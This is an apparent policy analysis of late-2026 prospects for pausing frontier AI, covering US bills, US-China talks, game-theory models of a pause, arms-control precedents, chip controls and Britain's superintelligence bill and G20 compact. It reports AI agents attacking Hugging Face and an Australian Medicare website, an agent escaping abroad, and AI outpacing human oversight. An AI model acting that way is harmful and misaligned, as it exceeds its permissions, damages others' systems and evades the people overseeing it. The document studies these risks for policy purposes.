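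Other bills have supporters in both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable federal standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. None of these measures would stop the whole industry, though they might stop a particular model.

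Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat could make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump, and could persuade Trump to replace his advisers and sign such a law. The National Law Review says comprehensive legislation may still not become law without a major incident, citing the veto, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats over licensing and liability.

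The cautious forecast better fits Trump's conduct since the election. On 20 November he announced plans to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, to protect the US lead in computing. This does not suggest that defeat had changed his aims. But targeted measures could pass within a larger bill, such as the annual defence bill. If Democrats added funding for testing and verification to that bill, Trump would have to veto all of it to block the funding.

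### What voters have been asked

In an October survey, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, according to The National Law Review, which does not give the wording of the question. This is not evidence that they want a halt, because "more regulation" could mean anything from labelling AI-generated pictures to banning superintelligence.

In the Future of Life Institute's more relevant 2025 poll, 64 per cent favoured holding off on superintelligence. But support might fall if the question mentioned lost investment or the possibility that China would continue development. Negotiators would learn more from a poll that specified the activity to be stopped, the length of the halt and the countries taking part.

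Voters had a more direct say over data centres. More than 30 local measures to restrict them passed in November, according to Hashim, who nevertheless thinks AI did not decide the election. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* warns against reading too much into the results, since 21 of the measures were in Ohio and some only changed planning rules. Even so, Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US capacity.

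Local bans might slow frontier AI without any federal decision, but they would be a poor substitute for a moratorium. They would not bind China or stop companies from training models in existing data centres. Companies could also build abroad, though this would cost more if Trump carried out his threat of penalties. Most local voters were deciding about land, power and water in their area, and few had reason to consider how a halt should work.

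### What could change before January 2029

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the administration responded with a voluntary accord and new task forces but continued to reject a pause. A much worse accident could change the American position faster than an election. Trump would probably find a halt politically attractive only if an incident killed Americans or shut down essential services. Even then, the government might instead crack down on one company or speed up development of AI for defence, without any international agreement.

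Trump could open negotiations on limits without waiting for Congress. Clayton, Rubio, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have some influence over that decision, and a new adviser might present a verified agreement as a way to preserve the American lead. When Trump needs senators' votes for a nominee, they might ask him to publish the framework for reviewing models or to give the testing centre more money. Either request would be much easier to grant than a moratorium.

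If Trump left office early, JD Vance would succeed him. Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris summit gives little reason to expect a different policy.

The 2028 presidential campaign may bring a clearer choice on AI. Potential candidates have begun to publish plans, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced proposals for regulation in September. A candidate who promised to negotiate a halt could have experts draft an agreement during the campaign, but could not sign it as president before 20 January 2029.

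## China, and whether two rivals could keep to a pause

To negotiate a halt, a US president would need a Chinese government willing to sign an agreement and a way to tell whether China was complying. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments began a new series of talks on AI. Their public accounts of the talks cover accidents, testing and human control, but no limit on development.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

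On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, because Biden's officials had already discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. Because it is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

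A day later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. China's State Council published its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical. Each describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel".

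The American and Chinese texts differ on the date of the next exchange and the name of the technology. The White House said the exchange would take place "by" November, and the State Council said "in" November. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text calls it AI, as Chinese state media still did in English two months later.

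Neither government explained how the channel would work. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents, and the United States has no such federal law. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

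The channel could still prevent a crisis. If American AI agents attacked Chinese infrastructure the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

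On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November Gilad Abiri also wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the meeting was due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

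Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer co-ordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it includes no agreement on military decisions. The agreement Bessent described would greatly extend the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would not slow the training of any model.

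### What China has asked for

Chinese policy combines warnings about AI with a demand for the freedom to develop it. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's government published in October 2023, calls for human control of AI, risk-based testing, and UN discussions on an international institution to govern the technology. It also claims an equal right for all countries to develop AI, and opposes blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct this development. In July 2025 China published an action plan that favours shared infrastructure, open-source models and a central role for the UN.

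None of these texts endorses a halt, nor do the Chinese statements of September and November 2026. China's support for the Bletchley Declaration did not commit it to one. The Chinese professors who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk did so as individuals.

China already controls the release of AI at home. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. The rules exempt internal research and development, so they do not restrict frontier training. But this check before release gives Chinese officials something to discuss with Americans who are considering one. Abiri proposed making developers' duties before release the next subject of the dialogue.

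*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, set out a more detailed Chinese agenda. It proposed that the two countries define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also proposed giving more countries a say. The shared definitions and reporting rules would be useful in a treaty, though a commentary does not commit the government. Involving more countries would be harder for the Trump administration, which prefers direct deals to international bodies.

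A joint halt would have the drawback for China of freezing the American lead, but it would also stop that lead from growing. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He also thought September's modest results might be near the most the relationship would allow. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead.

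### When racing is the best choice

Game theory can show what would have to change. In the table below, each country chooses whether to pause or race. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative and assume that neither government fears a catastrophe.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
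| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China face the same prisoner's dilemma as AI companies. If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore better whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. Both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together.

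If both governments believe that racing by either country has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that destroys everything they value, every payoff that involves racing falls by half.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now prefers a joint pause to racing alone, but pausing alone is still the worst result. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The best choice depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the other country will pause, the expected payoffs are:

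- Pause: 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Race: 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1

Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, that is, when *p* is above one half. A government that thinks its rival is more likely than not to cheat should race, even though it would prefer that both paused. Inspections help by raising *p*.

The fear of catastrophe does not have to be as high as 50 per cent to change the game. If *q* is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − *q*), which drops below 3 once *q* exceeds 25 per cent. Above that level, a country should pause if

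*p* > 2(1 − *q*) / (1 + 2*q*)

At a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would need to be at least 87.5 per cent sure that the other side would keep to the pause, but at a 75 per cent risk, 20 per cent would be enough. These thresholds are based on counting defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. If defeat without a catastrophe were worth 1 instead of 0, the trust needed at a 50 per cent risk would fall from one half to one third.

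For a pause to hold, both governments have to believe in the danger. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 50 per cent and China puts it at 10 per cent. China would value racing alone at 3.6 and would race whatever the United States did. Knowing this, the United States would race too, despite its own fears, because it would get 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Shared testing methods could therefore matter more than they seem to, because they might lead officials in both countries to similar estimates of the risk.

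A government might also fear a race but trust itself to build AI safely if it had no competitor. If it thinks developing AI alone carries only a 10 per cent risk, it again faces the prisoner's dilemma, however deadly it thinks a two-sided race would be. American officials' thinking seems closer to this than to the stag hunt. Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. It is unclear from Xi's statements about human control how dangerous he thinks AI is.

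### Gan's model of an agreement that expires

A pause might not last even if the two rivals trusted each other when they signed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long they would have reason to comply. The paper is a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output himself.

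The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is the spread of methods from the leader:

follower's progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan sets *δ* at 10.6 per cent a month, and diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows, so its progress from diffusion slows and it takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

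By this calculation, the United States could pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead, which is much longer than any company has paused. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 per cent if both do. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent.

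That last figure assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its most advanced AI, perhaps because that country uses it to protect the world. If the other country later finishes its own system and faces its own risk, the figure is 79 per cent. So the benefit of a two-year pause depends almost entirely on what happens after it.

**What monitoring must achieve.** Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out undetected, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. Monitoring has to make cheating unprofitable. A country caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, because its rival restarts. If the chance of being caught in time is *c*, complying is at least as good when

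2.5 ≥ 1.0 × *c* + 3.2 × (1 − *c*)

This requires *c* to be about 32 per cent, so inspectors do not need to be nearly certain of catching a breakout. But a country that tried one anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation (2.5 minus 1.0), so it will refuse any inspection system that costs it more than that. A shorter response time requires more intensive inspection to reach the same 32 per cent, and the cost rises in proportion.

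**Why the pause has a time limit.** Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months. Neither country uses the new chips to build stronger AI, so the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. But a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of sufficient monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
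|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Eighteen point nine months into the pause, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think it worth the cost.

The figure of 18.9 months is an example, not a forecast, and small changes to Gan's assumptions move it a long way. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, and acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also assumes that a country can restart the moment it discovers a breakout, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. He counts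 being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement could hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It could not start |
| Responding to a breakout takes two months | 10.9 |
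| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It could not start |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. If chips accumulate during a halt and nothing else changes, each government has less and less time to respond to cheating. The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes a pause from 2035 to 2040, and Finke proposed five years, both far beyond anything in the table. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove the cause. MIRI's draft treaty would allow this by capping chip production.

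In Gan's model, fear of a shared catastrophe can bring two rivals to an agreement but also make it harder to punish the one that breaks it. His main example assumes that governments see a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race. When he uses the 80 per cent from his own simulation, a leader that discovers cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart development is not credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has reduced the risk, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

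### Three precedents

American and Soviet leaders limited nuclear weapons while each still regarded the other as its main enemy. By 1972 both had large arsenals, neither could win by building a few more missiles, and satellites could count silos. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and no inspector had to enter a Soviet base until the missile treaty of 1987. Gan notes that an American assessment of a later nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

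These agreements restricted what the parties could count. The 1972 freeze covered missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding them. A cap on training compute would have a similar weakness, because it would not limit improvements in algorithms. The agreements also depended on political relations between the parties. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

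Cheating on an AI halt could bring an advantage much faster than hiding missiles did. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference to either superpower, because both could retaliate from submarines, but a country that secretly built superintelligence might not leave its rival time to respond. Inspections would also be more intrusive than satellite photographs. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security.

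The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example of how a ban without inspections can fail. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the convention opened for signature in 1972 with no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

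The Biological Weapons Convention established that germ weapons were unacceptable, and most countries seem to have obeyed it, but the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to Washington, did not. Biological research is hard to monitor because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons in an ordinary-looking building. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets. Washington could raise both objections to AI inspections. Frontier training is currently easier to find than a germ laboratory because it needs so many chips, but small-scale AI research is not.

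The Montreal Protocol succeeded against a different kind of problem. A few companies made most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. The American government calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the cuts would cost, so it had reason to act even if some countries did not. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Countries therefore did better by joining and complying than by staying out.

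China has corrected a breach of this treaty after scientists detected it. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. The scientists had detected the emissions from monitoring stations in other countries, without inspecting Chinese factories.

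Five years of undetected cheating did limited damage to the ozone layer, but in Gan's example, a leader that took more than a year to discover a breakout would already have lost its lead. Later in the pause, it would have even less time. CFC-11 also offered no route to global dominance, whereas frontier AI has no substitute with the same military value. Montreal is useful as a precedent for controlling the supply chain. MIRI's draft would likewise reserve chips for members, though this would put less pressure on a country that could make its own.

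### Chip controls as lever and irritant

The United States already denies China its best AI chips, which gives it something to offer in a negotiation. Bessent told reporters in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese customers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own supply, and he thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort.

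IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to give the United States more time and leverage to manage automated AI research. Gan's model supports the argument about time, but only modestly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months, so protecting American methods from theft might achieve more than restricting hardware. Gan does not estimate either policy's cost or feasibility.

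The controls also make an agreement less attractive to China. In Gan's main example, the two countries have equal chances of gaining control in a race, and the last supportable month is 18.9. If the leader's chance rises to 55 per cent, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more reason to break it, and the last supportable month falls to 10.8. At 60 per cent, it falls to 2.9. The calculations keep the catch-up time the same, but chip controls might lengthen it, so their overall effect on an agreement is uncertain.

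The dispute in November showed how easily the export controls can hinder cooperation. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to repair the harm.

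The controls did not stop the leaders from meeting, and Trump has treated the controls as negotiable. He put off tougher limits before the trip, saying "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", and suggested that Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. The two countries' trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chips could become part of the bargaining over its renewal.

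If Washington trades the controls away for tariff cuts or farm purchases, it cannot use them again to obtain inspections. For a future halt, it would do better to license chips in return for registration and access, since inspectors can count a chip that a company buys openly but may never find a smuggled one. But more chips would shorten the time China needed to break out of the halt. In Gan's model, a follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States would therefore want inspections working before it delivered the chips, while China would want the chips before it admitted inspectors. The offer also loses value as China's own chip industry improves.

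## September to December 2026: the UK rejects a ban and seeks a G20 compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, which lets it propose an AI agreement to both the American and Chinese governments. Some British parliamentarians wanted that agreement to ban superintelligence, but in September the government refused to back a ban. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" and proposed the Manchester Compact, under which companies could keep building more powerful models.

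### What Alex Sobel's bill would ban

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI had written it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition would spare courts the comparison with human intellect that the American bill from Sanders and Casar would require. But it might cover a system that was very good at hacking and poor at everything else, and nobody could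 safely build a system to test whether it met the definition.

ControlAI therefore added rules on three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources**, which must include computing power. Suppliers chosen by the Home Secretary would record who used their chips, how much they used and, where known, for what purpose.
- **Skills**, meaning an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in these skills.
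- **Accelerants**, which must include automated AI research. Pursuing it would be a crime if the AI shaped the aims or methods of the research and no person had approved them before each main stage.

The rule on skills covers far more than superintelligence. A stronger general-purpose model is usually better at hacking too, so a laboratory in London might struggle to train one legally. If its work improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence, and would then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Individuals could go to prison for life for developing superintelligence or automating AI research. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The bill could therefore halt much frontier development in Britain, including some of Google DeepMind's.

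The proposed law would not criminalise development work done wholly outside the UK. Instead, it would require the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and to convene a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. Those duties matter more to a global moratorium than the criminal offences do, and ministers could carry them out without a new law.

### The bill's chances and the letter to Burnham

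Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and MPs' own bills compete for a few Fridays in each session. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out, after which a single objection stops a bill from progressing that day. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, and MLex notes that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

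The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day. Even if they did, the bill had little chance of going further without the government's support.

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham supporting it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. Baroness Foster and Lord Goldsmith, who had spoken in the Lords debates in January, also signed. The signatories asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and to build "a coalition of the willing".

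The signatories made up about 5 per cent of the members of the two houses. Sobel said over 125 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's wider campaign for binding regulation, so at least 50 of them had not signed the letter. Some may have been serving ministers, who do not sign letters against government policy, and others may have wanted regulation without a ban.

### The government's reasons for refusing

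The government had decided against the bill before the letter arrived. On the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Ministers later called the bill the wrong approach.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* said that week that AI's risks cross borders and "no country can tackle them alone", so Britain would keep testing the most advanced models and base its decisions on evidence. This is a good argument against relying on a British ban, but a weaker one against Sobel's bill, which would also oblige ministers to negotiate with other countries.

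Sobel has also proposed an emergency power to shut down AI systems. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", which is worded differently from the bill's definition. Sobel told The Telegraph that such a system could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that Britain was not prepared for it.

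The main weakness of a British kill switch is that blocking a model in the UK would not stop anyone from developing it elsewhere. Ministers could shut down a dangerous system in a British data centre or cut off its British users, but an American developer could keep training its successor, and an agent that had escaped abroad could keep attacking British computers. The power would still be worth having to limit damage at home. ControlAI's draft bill contains a similar power, under which the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law.

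Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, instead called for a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which he stressed was "not a ban on innovation", according to LBC. He wrote to Burnham and to the heads of the UN and the OECD after two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. His treaty would set conditions for building superintelligence, while the international agreement Sobel wanted would forbid it.

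### Narayan's emphasis on defences

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whom Burnham had given a seat at the Cabinet table, set out the government's priorities in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. Much of the speech concerned protection against AI that others build. In two government pilots, frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in public systems, and a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he also promised procedures to contain incidents involving AI agents and help the people affected.

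He had a recent example from June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Global News reported. Australia has no frontier developer, so a ban on building superintelligence there would not have prevented the attack, though better defences might have.

Britain can build good defences without other governments' agreement, and they are useful whatever those governments decide. But they do not reduce the chance that somebody creates a system able to defeat them. The frontier models that found those weaknesses were probably American, so even the defensive part of British policy depends on foreign companies.

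### AISI's letter of 29 November

In September Burnham told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, but that he did not want to be a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Ten weeks later, his own officials gave him a more serious warning.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), signed by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is dated 29 November, and Burnham had it published the next day. Its main conclusion is that, on the present course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors wrote that they believed this but "remain highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that current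 safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Inc. Russia, a business news site, gave a detailed account of their evidence:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent.
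- At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year, the figure was about half a day.
- In September the agents' work, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

Neither company had reported that AI was developing new models entirely by itself. The directors thought partial automation was dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn late what the technology can do.

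According to Inc. Russia, the directors thought that automated research might speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. A shortage of computing power or training data might slow it, as might AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of their figures were the companies' own estimates. The OpenAI figures measure how much work agents do, and researchers could discard much of that work.

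An outside study published in November gives the warning some support. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, found that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes the objections that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public version for outsiders to judge the result properly, and that its fast-growing spending on compute might explain the improvement better than automated research does.

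### Burnham's evidence and the four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. He quoted AISI's conclusion and its uncertainty. He also told MPs that an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, although investigators had not established who was responsible.

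He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. Britain wants leaders to agree the Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes basing the compact on four guardrails. The third column of the table shows what a developer could still do under each one.

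| Guardrail | What it might require | What would remain legal |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Monitoring, and a way to shut down or correct a system | Training a more powerful system |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Disclosure rules and deadlines | Continuing after the report |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Access for outside evaluators | Continuing during the check, and perhaps after a bad result |
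| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | Support for uses in science and medicine, and protection against misuse | Any development for a permitted purpose |

None of the four would halt AI development, because they set no limit on training compute or capability and no date on which anyone must stop. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan also observed that the plan was not meant to stop AI development and was still only a British proposal. The compact is a set of common safety standards, one of the five kinds of proposal that governments have considered since 2023.

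The first guardrail comes closest to a halt, because "step in" could mean stopping a system that has gone wrong. In a stricter version, governments would also require developers to prove in advance that they could control a model. AISI's directors found no reliable evidence that current methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, so the stricter version would stop developers from building them until they had that proof. Burnham has not said that he wants this version.

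AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet near Miami later in December. Inc. Russia reports that the standards will be voluntary and will cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Each developer currently decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to that limit.

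### American resistance at the G20

The G20 decides by consensus, so the compact needs American consent, and Donald Trump will still be president when the leaders meet in Manchester. Stanciuc reported that Burnham planned to tell Trump in September that Britain would take a "measured approach". Trump had called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX", although Burnham pointed out that Trump had acknowledged some of AI's risks.

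The United States also has its own document, the Carolina Principles. Ministers from all G20 members, including China, Russia and Britain, endorsed it on 2 September, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The non-binding guidelines call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies for it and consider the cost of delaying useful products. Leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Miami, so Britain may begin its presidency just after agreeing to avoid creating the kind of body that a moratorium would need.

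The Manchester Compact could fit within these principles. Existing national institutes such as AISI could do the independent checks, and voluntary standards need no regulator. The compact and the White House accord both cover monitoring and outside auditors, so Trump could present most of Burnham's guardrails as an international version of his own accord. Incident reports to governments and the public would be the main addition.

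Some Americans who oppose broad limits on AI agree with Burnham's central principle. *Iron Makes Iron* opposes policies that would discourage the use of AI in AI research, but calls for laws and norms worldwide to stop companies from handing control of that research to AI. The midterm results may also help. If the new Democratic majorities in Congress required American developers to submit to independent tests, an international promise to do the same would add no further requirement.

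This makes a weak compact fairly likely. Features such as voluntary standards and national control would make it easier for Trump to accept, but would also leave development unchanged.

### What Britain can offer and what it depends on

Burnham describes Britain as an "honest broker" because it has good relations with the United States, the EU and China. Its best asset is AISI, and he has offered the institute's expertise to other countries that want to check frontier models. He also said the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyberattacks.

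AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the US government may also influence access. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. AISI confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October Narayan had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he admitted that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

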